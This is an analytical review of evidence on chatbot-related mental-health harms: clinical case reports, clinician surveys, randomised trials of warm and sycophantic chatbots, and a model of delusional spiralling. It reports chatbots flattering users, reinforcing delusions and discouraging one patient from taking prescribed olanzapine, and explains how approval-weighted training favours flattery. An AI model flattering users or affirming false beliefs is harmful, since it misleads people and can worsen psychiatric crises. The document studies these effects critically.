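Case reports describe individual patients in detail but can't show how common a harm is. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. He began using ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis, then for advice on self-development. Over eight weeks he developed severe mania. He believed that he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from American tariffs, and he contacted several politicians about it. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs. Seven months after leaving hospital, he had no symptoms and a full-time job.

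Østergaard concludes that the case supports the idea that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. The case does weaken the common objection that such patients were all obviously ill beforehand. But bipolar disorder often begins in early adulthood without warning, and mania makes people talk more, sleep less and take up grand projects. Someone in the first days of a manic episode might well spend all night with ChatGPT. The sequence of events is therefore consistent with either the chatbot starting the illness or the illness causing the heavy use.

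Two other reports from 2026 include chat logs. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who had taken a large dose of psilocybin mushrooms along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He then slept about five hours in six nights while talking at length to GPT-4o. When he asked whether he had created a parallel universe, one reply was, "You're not crazy… you might be a prototype for what's next." The chatbot also gave some sound advice, such as to get enough sleep and not to leave his job without a plan.

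Shah and Morrin think the drugs are the more likely cause of the episode, but their case is still good evidence that a chatbot can delay someone's treatment even if it had no part in making them ill. The chatbot played down the possibility of mania and discouraged the man from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic that the emergency department had prescribed. He refused to take it, citing the chatbot's advice. Neither record search counted such delays in treatment separately. The transcript covers only one chat, so the man could have asked for this style of reply in another.

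*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes the youngest of these patients, a 13-year-old girl who came to hospital with mania, delusions and hallucinations. Her parents found thousands of chatbot messages going back to three months before her arrival. The chatbot had told her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and had suggested that she had supernatural powers. She was later diagnosed with bipolar disorder. She also had a family history of mood disorder, earlier depressive symptoms, a probable viral infection and total insomnia, and she regularly drank caffeinated energy drinks. Even a detailed account of one patient cannot show how much the chatbot contributed compared with these other factors.

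Collections of cases need checking for duplicates. The woman who believed she could reach her dead brother, whose case Olisaeloka and colleagues summarise, seems to reappear in the literature that Shah and Morrin cite and among the stories clinicians told the *New York Times*. Someone adding up the three sources could count her three times. Some lists also contain entries that aren't patients. The case table in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a 2026 narrative review, includes an expert commentary as case 21 and another review as case 22.

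### Asking the clinicians

In January 2026 the *New York Times* published the experiences of more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists whose patients used chatbots. Most of the accounts were negative, though Becker's Behavioral Health reports that clinicians also described patients who practised skills with a chatbot or used it as a sounding board. One forensic psychiatrist in California had evaluated about 30 people for violent felonies in the previous year, and said that chatbot use had intensified the delusions of two of them before the crime.

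That psychiatrist's figure is more useful than the total of 100 because it has a denominator. But it counts only two people, seen by one specialist whose patients are all accused of serious violence. To interpret the survey as a whole, readers would need to know how many clinicians the newspaper approached and how many of them had seen nothing worth reporting, because clinicians with a striking story have more reason to answer a reporter.

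One respondent was a psychologist at Vanderbilt who had seen seven such patients in a year, some without any history of mental illness. These patients may be among the 28 in the record search, in which case the two sources are not independent. If all seven are, one clinician accounts for a quarter of the cases at a medical center with more than 200,000 mental health patients. The psychologist may work where first-episode patients arrive, or may ask about chatbots when many colleagues don't.

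In a smaller survey, the Society of Digital Psychiatry asked its members whether they had treated anyone whose beliefs or symptoms "were influenced by interactions with AI or chatbots", and 31 of the 93 who answered said yes. JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results* describes this as the share who had met a patient using AI for mental health purposes, which is a much milder claim. The original question is probably the better guide, because a third would be surprisingly low for mere use. In an American Psychological Association survey of more than 1,200 psychologists, 77% reported that their patients used AI, according to Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI*. The Society's result is a share of clinicians rather than patients, so each of the 31 could have seen only one such patient among hundreds.

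### The Human Line Project's list

The Human Line Project, the support group through which many of Moore and colleagues' participants came forward, keeps the longest known list of cases. According to Audience Intelligence, the BBC reported 414 cases on the list. That is about one case for every 2.2 million of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, whereas OpenAI's figure of 0.07% is about one in 1,400. Neither the list nor the chat logs from the group's members can be used to estimate how common such cases are.

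An account from the Pulitzer Center shows how chance affects who gets on the list. A man named Jim had recovered from a crisis that began while he was talking to Grok. Months later, he joined the group after seeing an article about it in the built-in news feed on his new phone. The list will therefore grow with press coverage even if the problem does not. It can still reveal patterns early, such as cases involving a chatbot other than ChatGPT.

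### Surveys on loneliness and depression

Loneliness and depression are common enough for ordinary surveys to measure. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) summarises many such surveys, most of which find that people who use chatbots heavily or for emotional support are worse off. For example, Danish high school students who turned to chatbots for social support were lonelier and had less support from other people than students who used them only for practical tasks or not at all. They were also more likely to open the chatbot when they felt low or lonely, which suggests that loneliness at least sometimes leads to chatbot use.

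Surveying the same people twice can help show whether distress precedes chatbot dependence or follows it. Huang and colleagues followed 3,843 adolescents and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, while dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. This is evidence against the simplest explanation, that chatbots make healthy teenagers depressed. But a meta-analysis of 21 papers found that greater loneliness was associated with more chatbot use, and vice versa. The adolescent study had only two rounds, so it could have missed an effect that appears quickly and fades or one that takes years to develop. Randomly assigning people to use chatbots tests cause and effect more directly.

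The scales used to measure dependence are another weakness. One survey of 1,000 users found light to moderate dependence in 76% of them. A scale that classes so many users as dependent is probably measuring ordinary habits too. Another survey found that dependence was associated with male sex, studying science, regular exercise and regular sleep. That profile would be unusual for an addiction, but it might fit students who rely on ChatGPT for coursework. Diel and colleagues point out that some scales mix practical with emotional reliance, and that nobody has checked the scales against a clinical assessment. Until someone does, the percentage of users they class as dependent shouldn't be read as the prevalence of emotional dependence.

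### What 119 papers leave unquantified

Diel and colleagues reviewed 119 papers and listed 22 kinds of harm. The list comes from 32 conceptual papers (essays, editorials and theoretical articles), so it records experts' worries rather than findings about chatbots. Thirteen of these papers mention data privacy, and nine mention suicide risk, psychosis or other severe cases. One mentions an oversupply of chatbots that leaves users unable to choose.

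| Subject | Papers | Most common type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Possible harms in general | 32 | Conceptual argument |
| Use for mental health support | 29 | Tests with invented patient messages |
| Reliance on chatbots for thinking | 15 | Correlations |
| Dependence on chatbots | 36 | One-time surveys looking for correlations |
| "AI psychosis" | 7 | Conceptual argument |

For most of the 22 harms, the review found no estimate of how often they occur or how badly they affect users. The many tests of chatbots' replies do not measure what users do next. Only one of the seven papers on psychosis contained new data. In it, Au Yeung and colleagues ran a test with scripted conversations and no patients.

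The review's literature search ended in November 2025, so it misses both record searches and the analyses of harmed users' logs. Its raters agreed only moderately on which papers to include (a kappa of .44), mostly because they differed over how much a paper had to focus on harm. Neither problem undermines the main point. The record searches added real patients but could not supply the missing rate, because neither team knew how many patients used a chatbot. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a 2026 study at a German outpatient clinic, notes that estimates of chatbot use are largely absent for clinical populations. Without them, nobody can calculate the risk per user, even in a hospital that records every case.

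### How to get a true rate

The easiest improvement would be to ask every patient about chatbot use at admission, whatever the diagnosis, and to record "no" as well as "yes". At present, if a patient's notes don't mention a chatbot, the patient may never have used one, or staff may never have asked. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* provides a structure for these questions. It covers whether and why patients use AI, how attached they are to it, whether it affects their grasp of reality or creates other risks, and how it affects their daily functioning.

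For research, clinicians should also record two dates: when the heavy use began and when relatives first noticed something wrong. Chat logs would make the first date exact if patients agreed to share them. Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions*, also want studies to measure the dose, such as hours per day and use at night. A risk that rises steadily with the dose would be better evidence than a yes or no on whether patients used a chatbot. But early psychosis disturbs sleep, so night-time use could be a symptom. The two dates would be most useful here, because they would help show which came first.

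The count also needs a defined population. Vanderbilt treats whoever goes there, and some Nashville residents go elsewhere. The Danish region is better for this because its psychiatric services cover 1.4 million known residents. If 30 in every 100,000 residents had a first psychotic episode each year, that would be 420 patients. Suppose routine questions show that 84 of them, or 20%, were using a chatbot for several hours a day before their first symptoms.

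The 20% needs a comparison group, as in any case-control study. If a survey finds that 10% of residents of the same age and sex use chatbots that heavily, the patients' odds of heavy use are 2.25 times as high (0.25 compared with 0.11). Researchers would still have to consider loneliness, drug use and family history.

A third approach compares the number of first episodes before and after chatbots became popular, without asking anyone about chatbots. It would catch cases that no clinician connected with a chatbot, and it would exclude from the increase people who would have fallen ill anyway. However, it can detect only large effects. With 420 cases expected a year, chance alone moves the total by about 20 in either direction. A 5% rise would add 21 cases, too few to distinguish from chance, while a 20% rise would add 84, enough to stand out.

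National data would reduce the role of chance, but drug use, access to care and diagnostic habits also change from year to year, and any of these changes could hide a small effect or be mistaken for one. Comparing age groups that adopted chatbots at different speeds would remove some of these influences. If chatbots contribute to psychosis, cases should rise fastest in the groups that adopted them fastest, though young adults also differ from older ones in their drug use.

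The three catalyst cases at Vanderbilt in 40 months come to about one a year. If that is close to the true rate, comparing yearly totals will not detect such cases, and only routine questions could. If the notes recorded only one case in 50, the true rate would be about 45 a year, which might be visible in the totals of a hospital that size.

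## Experiments on dependence and false belief

In a randomised trial, researchers assign people to different chatbots by chance. Unlike the groups in hospital notes and surveys, these groups start out alike on average, even in ways nobody has recorded. If they later differ by more than chance would explain, the chatbot is the likely cause. Trials published since 2025 show that a chatbot's design affects how attached people feel to it and how sure they are that they're right. Most of the effects are small, and no trial has been large enough to detect the rare, severe cases that clinicians describe.

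### What researchers may do to volunteers

No ethics committee would let researchers try to make someone psychotic, suicidal or unable to give up a companion app. Researchers therefore look for mild, reversible changes, such as sadness when the conversations end or misplaced confidence in the answer to a puzzle. Their trials still need safeguards. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues gave every participant a button that ended the session and alerted the team. Participants pressed it only for technical problems.

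### Scales for loneliness and dependence

The first four scales below come from a trial by MIT and OpenAI, which Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. Kirk and colleagues used the fifth.

| What it measures | Scale | Range | Sample item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | UCLA Loneliness Scale, 8 items | 1–4 | "I lack companionship" |
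| Contact with people | Lubben Social Network Scale, 6 items | 0–5 | Number of friends the person can talk to about private matters |
| Emotional dependence | Five items from the Affective Dependence Scale, reworded for chatbots | 1–5 | "I think I am emotionally dependent on the chatbot" |
| Problematic use | Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, 11 items | 1–5 | "I have attempted to reduce my chatbot usage but without success" |
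| Separation distress | One question | 0–100 | "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week" |

The Lubben scale counts people rather than hours, so someone who sees the same three friends half as often can keep the same score. The ordinary volunteers in the MIT trial scored near the minimum on both chatbot scales. After a week, their average score was 1.45 for dependence and 1.20 for problematic use, where 1 means disagreeing with every item. Most participants therefore had almost no room to improve, and a change in the average may come from a small minority.

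### The four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI

Fang and colleagues asked American adults to talk to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of three versions (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal topics, non-personal topics or anything the person liked). Participants received $100 for finishing. The final results include 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled.

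The first three columns of figures compare randomly assigned groups. The last compares people who chose to talk for different lengths of time.

| Outcome | Neutral voice vs text | Expressive voice vs text | Personal vs open topics | More daily use (one standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Contact with people | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference | −0.05 |
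| Emotional dependence | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.06 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.04 |

All these effects are small. Participants' loneliness scores at the start had a standard deviation of 0.77, so a difference of 0.04 points is about a twentieth of a standard deviation. The direction is still interesting, because an expressive voice was associated with less dependence than plain text, and many people would expect it to create more.

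The link between heavy use and loneliness is a correlation, because the trial did not randomly assign how long people used ChatGPT. Participants had to talk for five minutes but could continue as long as they liked. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but someone whose relationship ended in week two might become lonelier and therefore talk to ChatGPT more. The log analysis from the same project has the same limitation. To find out whether longer use causes loneliness, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different amounts of use, such as 5 or 30 minutes a day.

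Even the randomised comparisons have limitations. The analysis adjusts for daily use, but the version people got affected how long they talked (4.35 minutes a day with text and 6.16 with the expressive voice). Longer use was associated with worse scores, so this adjustment makes the voices look better than an unadjusted comparison would. The researchers also took their baseline measure of dependence after the first week of use, so the analysis partly removes any effect that appeared in that week. Finally, 61% of those who enrolled are missing from the results, so the remaining groups may no longer be comparable.

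Loneliness and contact with people both fell slightly across the whole trial. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether it caused either change. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both.

### A month with a warmer or colder chatbot

Kirk and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, ran a larger trial with fewer dropouts. They recruited 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census, to have a five-to-ten-minute conversation every weekday for four weeks, and about 90% finished.

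Llama-3.1-70B, the model behind the chatbot, represents text as long lists of numbers while it computes a reply. The researchers found a direction in those numbers that separates warm, personal replies from formal ones. To change the chatbot's manner, they multiplied this direction by a chosen value, λ, and added the result to the numbers. At λ = +1 the chatbot joked, expressed feelings and spoke of its own experiences. At −1 it was cold and businesslike, and at 0 the model was unchanged. Written instructions can produce similar behaviour, but a user can often talk a chatbot out of them, so people in one group could end up with a chatbot that behaved like another group's.

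The main comparison is between people who got a relationship-seeking model (λ above 0) and people who got a relationship-avoiding one (λ below 0).

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was (0–100) | +7.4 |
| Feeling understood (0–100) | +10.3 |
| Separation distress (0–100) | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future (0–100) | +5.8 |
| Emotional health (standard deviations) | 0.00 (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) |
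| Social health (standard deviations) | +0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10) |

The warm models' lead over the cold ones in engagement fell from 11 points in the first session to 4 points by the twentieth. Yet participants grew sadder about the conversations ending, mostly in the final week, when they were about to lose access. Kirk and colleagues compare this to findings in addiction research that people can keep wanting something even as they like it less.

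The strongest effects came from a moderate setting, λ = 0.5, and people found the warmest setting off-putting. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.28, so ordinary chatbots were already fairly close to the setting that produced the most attachment.

To avoid relying only on questionnaires, the researchers told participants at the end that the servers would shut down, then gave them the choice to leave or spend unpaid time saying goodbye. Of those who had talked to a chatbot for a month, 44% said goodbye, and their odds of saying goodbye were twice those of people in a parallel trial who had talked to a chatbot only once. But overall, people were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to warm models than to cold ones, partly because many also said goodbye to the coldest.

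Kirk and colleagues also report that about 25% of people given a warm model showed signs of "dependency formation", compared with about 21% of those given a cold one, a difference of one person in every 23. But they counted anyone whose liking for the chatbot fell and whose separation distress rose, however slightly. Many people who miss a television series after it ends would meet a similar standard. It is far milder than this report's definition of emotional dependence, so the figure doesn't mean that one in 23 users became addicted.

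The trial found neither harm nor benefit to mental health from the warm models. People felt slightly better right after talking to them, but this also faded. Participants assigned to discuss their feelings ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those assigned to discuss politics. A comparison with the one-session trial suggests that this was because the political conversations helped, not because the emotional ones hurt, but the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials.

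It also isn't certain that warmth caused the attachment, because the same adjustment made the model more sycophantic. Its score on a standard sycophancy test rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at +1.5, so the people with warmer chatbots probably got more flattery too.

### Flattering advice

Two teams varied sycophancy directly. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how often 11 models endorse what people say they have done. The models did so 49% more often than humans did. When Reddit users had agreed that someone was in the wrong, the models still took that person's side in 51% of cases.

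Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants described a real conflict from their past and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. The researchers write in their 2025 preprint that they kept to fairly minor conflicts to limit distress.

| Result, on a seven-point scale | Imagined conflict, two experiments | Own conflict, live chat |
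|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 and +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 and −1.04 | −0.49 |

These are large effects for a few minutes of reading or chat. The letters participants wrote to the other person also differed: 75% of those who had seen the disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had seen the flattering one. These judgements did not depend on whether participants thought the reply came from a person or an AI, so a label stating that a chatbot is not human would probably not help.

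Cheng and colleagues' experiments had no neutral chatbot because participants often took neutral replies as agreement. Without one, the whole gap between the groups could come from disapproval making people contrite rather than flattery making them stubborn. In the live chat, nobody checked who had been at fault, so some participants who felt more in the right may have been correct.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did include a neutral chatbot and found smaller effects. In a supplementary experiment with 1,099 people, participants blamed the other person no more after one conversation with a sycophantic AI than after one with a neutral AI. This supports the suspicion that disapproval explains part of Cheng and colleagues' result but doesn't refute it, because they asked about apologising rather than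 blame.

The main trial by Ibrahim and colleagues lasted three weeks and had 1,364 participants. They discussed personal problems every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or used no AI. The sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. A random person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than a random person from the sycophantic group about 56% of the time, versus 50% if there were no effect. The sycophantic group also became more inclined to take problems to the AI relative to friends and family, but did not spend less time with other people.

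The title's claim about effort rests on a separate study of 592 people. After a single conversation, they expected that making a friend or partner understand them would take more effort. Because the study covered only one conversation, it can't show a change over time.

Both teams found that people like flattery. In the live chat experiment by Cheng and colleagues, participants were 13% more willing to return to the flattering chatbot. The word "dependence" in that paper's title refers to this willingness to return and to greater trust. The experiments did not test whether anyone found the chatbot hard to give up. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. They chose it because it was easy to talk to and made them feel understood, while those who preferred the challenging AI tended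 to cite its objectivity.

### Companion apps over three weeks and over a year

Trials of companion chatbots are scarcer, and not all their results suggest harm. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a preregistered trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

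This is useful evidence against the idea that companion apps are addictive for everyone. But a trial with about 90 people per group has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least 0.4 standard deviations, so this one would probably have missed effects as small as those Ibrahim and colleagues found.

The best evidence over a longer period comes from a survey rather than a trial. For *Living with AI Companions* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. By then, 108 of the 439 had stopped using it. People who had used it intensively at the start tended to keep using it and to use it more for companionship. Those still heavily engaged a year later had lower well-being and spent less time with other people in person.

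The researchers interpret this as displacement, in which the chatbot takes time away from human company. But they measured in-person contact only in the second survey, together with well-being and current chatbot use, so the data can't show which came first. Use in the first survey predicted well-being a year later only through continued use, and that effect was tiny. One standard deviation more intense use at the start went with 0.03 standard deviations lower well-being.

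Zhang and colleagues cite other studies, including short experiments, in which companion apps reduced loneliness and helped users feel heard. The apps could relieve loneliness in the short term and still displace human relationships in the long term, and a trial would need to last months to compare the two effects.

### How a rational user could come to believe a falsehood

None of these trials tried to induce delusions, but *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) studies them with a mathematical model. An ideal Bayesian adjusts their confidence in a claim exactly as much as the evidence warrants. If such a person can spiral into delusion, careless thinking can't be the whole explanation.

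In the model, a user wonders whether a vaccine is dangerous. In fact it is safe. Each exchange has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, drawn at random according to their current confidence. Someone who is 60% sure the vaccine is dangerous says so 60% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately looks at two news reports. For a safe vaccine, each report has a 60% chance of being reassuring and a 40% chance of being alarming. For a dangerous one, these chances would be reversed.
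3. The chatbot chooses what to tell the user. With probability π it is sycophantic and gives whichever report best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, inventing one if necessary. Otherwise, it picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user updates their belief and the next exchange begins.

At first the user assumes that the chatbot is always impartial. The update is

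new odds = old odds × P(report | dangerous) / P(report | safe)

An alarming report therefore multiplies the odds that the vaccine is dangerous by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and a reassuring one divides them by 1.5. If the user starts from even odds, their confidence depends only on the number of alarming reports they have received minus the number of reassuring ones.

| Surplus of alarming reports | Odds of "dangerous" | Confidence in the falsehood |
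|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 2 | 2.25 | 69% |
| 4 | 5.1 | 84% |
| 8 | 25.6 | 96% |
| 12 | 129.7 | 99.2% |

With an impartial chatbot, only 40% of reports are alarming, so confidence in the falsehood tends to fall. With a sycophantic one, the reports depend on what the user already believes. If *p* is the user's current confidence that the vaccine is dangerous, the chance that the next report is alarming is

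(1 − π) × 0.4 + π × *p*

If the chatbot is sycophantic half the time, the chance of an alarming report at *p* = 50% is 45%, so reports still slightly favor the truth. After just two alarming reports in a row, *p* reaches 69% and the chance rises to about 55%. The user's belief then tends to grow, because each alarming report makes them more likely to voice the fear that produces the next one. This can happen without any aim to persuade. A user who starts with two reassuring reports will probably end up confident of the truth.

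Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 exchanges for each level of sycophancy and counted how many users became 99% sure of the falsehood at any point. Almost none did with an impartial chatbot, but half did with one that was always sycophantic, because its reports had no connection to the truth. Even when the chatbot was sycophantic 10% of the time (π = 10%), spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial one. A chatbot that invented reports at random, regardless of the user's opinion, caused fewer spirals, so in the model agreeing with the user does harm beyond that of the false information.

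### Two remedies

The first remedy is to stop the chatbot from inventing anything, though it can still choose which true report to mention. If the user says the vaccine is dangerous, an always-sycophantic chatbot can give an alarming report whenever at least one of the two reports is alarming, which happens 64% of the time. If the user says it is safe, the chatbot gives an alarming report only when both are alarming, which happens 16% of the time. The chance of an alarming report is then 0.16 + 0.48 × *p*, where *p* is the user's confidence in the false claim that the vaccine is dangerous. This chance passes one half once the user is about 71% sure. Spirals become rarer but still occur, even though everything the chatbot says is true.

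The other remedy is to warn the user. An informed user knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic but initially has no idea how much, and uses its replies to estimate both its sycophancy and the vaccine's safety. This greatly reduces spirals. Moderately sycophantic chatbots are the most likely to fool such a user, because constant flattery is easier to detect. When both remedies are used, a chatbot that flatters with only true statements misleads informed users more often than one that makes things up, because selective truth is harder to detect.

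However, the remaining risk for informed users is small. If a claim is false, a user who reasons correctly and understands the source will see evidence of 99 to 1 in its favour in at most about one case in 99. Averaged over all the levels of sycophancy the user considers possible, no more than about 1% of informed users can therefore become 99% sure of the falsehood. The title's "even in ideal Bayesians" is true, but the high rates in the simulations come from users who misunderstand what kind of source they are dealing with. Chandra and colleagues note that even a small increase matters, since 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

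### What a critic would question in the model

In the model, the user hears only from the chatbot. Honest reports from a friend, a doctor or a newspaper would pull the user's belief back towards the truth, so the model fits isolated users best.

The result also depends on how likely the user thinks the belief is at the start. Even odds are reasonable for a question someone is unsure about, but few people would give even odds that they are a prophet. If the user began at one in 1,000, they would need a surplus of 29 alarming reports instead of 12, and they would almost never voice the belief that sets off the process. Chandra and colleagues say that a less favourable starting point lowers the rate of spirals without changing the pattern. For outlandish beliefs, it may lower the rate almost to zero unless something else, such as an illness or the chatbot itself, introduces the idea.

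The realistic value of π is also uncertain. Chandra and colleagues cite a study that puts it at 50% to 70%. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reports that the same study found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases, but that models switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7%. The model's flatterer ignores the truth completely, so 14.7% may be the better estimate of π.

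Being 99% confident in a falsehood isn't the same as having a clinical delusion. The model's simulated user would return to 50% confidence after 12 reassuring reports from a trusted source, whereas a delusion typically resists such evidence. The model also leaves out sleep loss, mania and emotional attachment. It shows that sycophancy could be enough to produce false certainty, but not that it did so in the patients described in the clinical reports.

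### A test with a number puzzle

Batista and Griffiths developed a similar theory and tested it on people. In their version, the chatbot always produces examples that fit the user's guess. Each user then becomes more confident in their guess, but on average users' beliefs move no closer to the truth.

In one experiment, 557 people saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but most people guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". Over three rounds, GPT-5.1 supplied further examples, and participants stated their guess and how sure they were.

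| How the chatbot chose examples | Share who found the rule |
|---|---|
| At random from sequences that fit the rule | 29.5% |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| Freely, with instructions to be flattering | 11.8% |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| Freely, with no special instructions | 5.9% |

People who used ordinary GPT-5.1 did worst, finding the rule a fifth as often as those who saw random examples. Yet in a median of 5.4 minutes, their confidence rose about as much as that of people who used a chatbot instructed to be sycophantic. This is good evidence that a chatbot can make people more confident without making them more correct.

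The experiment is weaker evidence about flattery. The chatbot that praised participants did no worse than the ordinary one, so the unhelpful examples seem to matter more than the praise. GPT-5.1 may also have produced obvious sequences such as 8-10-12 because people usually write them, regardless of the participant's guess. The direct comparison between confirming and contradicting examples was not statistically significant. People also have little reason to cling to a theory about three even numbers, whereas a belief about a secret mission can become central to someone's life.

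### From mild effects to severe cases

People in the trials spent less time talking to chatbots than people in the severe cases. Participants in the MIT trial averaged 5.3 minutes a day with ChatGPT, or about two and a half hours over the month. A typical Character.AI user spends nearly that long on the platform in a day. The heaviest user in the trial averaged 28 minutes a day, while some patients in the clinical reports talked through the night.

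The volunteers were also well enough to complete a month of surveys. The MIT trial excluded anyone who missed three daily tasks in a row within a week. Someone who became manic in week two might well stop filling in questionnaires, and the analysis would then omit the kind of case that matters most. Researchers should follow up everyone who drops out and report why they left, at least for hospital admissions and other serious events.

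Payment also makes the results harder to interpret. People who are paid to talk to a chatbot may treat it as a task and stop when the payments end, which would understate dependence. But paid trials can also exaggerate effects, because they make people who would never discuss their feelings with a chatbot do so every day, and because participants who guess the purpose may give the answers they think the researchers want.

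The hardest problem is that averages can hide large changes in a few people. A rise of 0.03 points in average loneliness could mean that everyone became slightly lonelier, or that 3% of people became a full point lonelier and nobody else changed. If only one person in 1,000 became two points lonelier, the average would rise by 0.002, which no trial of this size could detect.

An average effect near zero doesn't rule out an increase in severe cases either. Kirk and colleagues' result for emotional health is compatible with a decline of 0.05 standard deviations. If emotional health follows a bell curve and one person in 1,000 is already low enough to need hospital care, a decline of that size in everyone would raise the number who need it by about 18%. Whether real harm is spread this evenly is unknown, but the clinical cases suggest that it isn't.

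### How many people a trial would need

If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 1,000 during a trial like MIT's, we would expect about one case among the 981 people who finished, and a 37% chance of seeing none.

To have an 80% chance of detecting the harm at the usual 5% significance level, each of two equal groups needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

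people, where *p*₀ is the share harmed without the chatbot and *p*₁ the share harmed with it. The answer depends on how often the same problem occurs anyway.

| Harmed without the chatbot | Harmed with it | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 7,800 | 15,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 | 47,000 |
| 1% | 1.1% | 163,000 | 326,000 |

The sample size in the middle row is a reasonable planning figure for a rare psychiatric crisis, and it is 48 times that of the MIT trial. If only 39% of participants finished, as in that trial, the researchers would have to enrol about 122,000 people, and paying each finisher $100 would cost $4.7 million. These totals assume that the harm appears within the trial. If it affects one user in 1,000 per year, a four-week trial would need about 13 times as many people.

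Only a very well-funded outside group could run such a trial, although companies already run product tests on this scale. A trial that recruited people at higher risk would cost less. If 1% of them would have a crisis anyway and the chatbot raised that to 2%, about 2,300 people per group would be enough. Giving a sycophantic chatbot to people at risk of psychosis would be unethical, but researchers could recruit people who already use one heavily and give half of them a less sycophantic version. Fewer crises in that half would be direct evidence that sycophancy contributes to severe harm, and the trial would not expose anyone to a risk they weren't already taking.

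## Detecting design that keeps people talking

Researchers built or modified the chatbots in most of the trials described so far. Companies decide how deployed chatbots behave, and critics accuse them of choosing whatever keeps people talking. This accusation combines three claims, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for all three.

### Engaging, optimized or harmful

| Claim | What would support it | What would not be enough |
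|---|---|---|
| The product is engaging | Figures for time spent and return visits | A few heavy users |
| The company optimized it for engagement | Training signals, release criteria, internal targets | Long conversations |
| The optimization harms users | Worse outcomes among people who got the optimized version than among similar people who didn't | An internal target |

People may spend hours on a product because it is useful or fun, as they do with novels whose authors never tested a chapter on readers. The hours people spend on Character.AI therefore don't show by themselves that it was designed to keep them talking.

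Whether a company optimized its product to keep people talking depends on how it trained the model and chose which version to release. Training a chatbot to win users' approval also counts as this kind of optimization, even if nobody at the company wants users to become dependent.

A design harms users if they end up worse off than they would have been with a different version. A memo that sets a usage target can't establish this.

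### How approval ratings produce flattery

In reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, the model writes replies, the company scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the scores combine several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

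Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan, and training considers only accuracy and approval. A candid reply scores 0.8 for accuracy and 0.5 for approval. A flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If *w* is the weight on approval, then

reward = (1 − *w*) × accuracy + *w* × approval

The candid reply scores higher at a weight of 10% (0.77 to 0.72), but the flattering reply scores higher at 30% (0.76 to 0.71). The scores are equal at 20%, so a modest increase in the weight can make training favour the flattering reply without anyone asking for flattery.

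Approval ratings also come too early to reflect later harm. Someone who quits a job on a chatbot's advice may have clicked thumbs-up months before their money runs out. The ratings leave out other people affected by a reply, such as a partner whom the chatbot has called unreasonable.

A company can select for flattery even if it never trains on ratings. If it tests several versions on users and releases the one they return to most, it will favor a flattering version whenever flattery brings people back.

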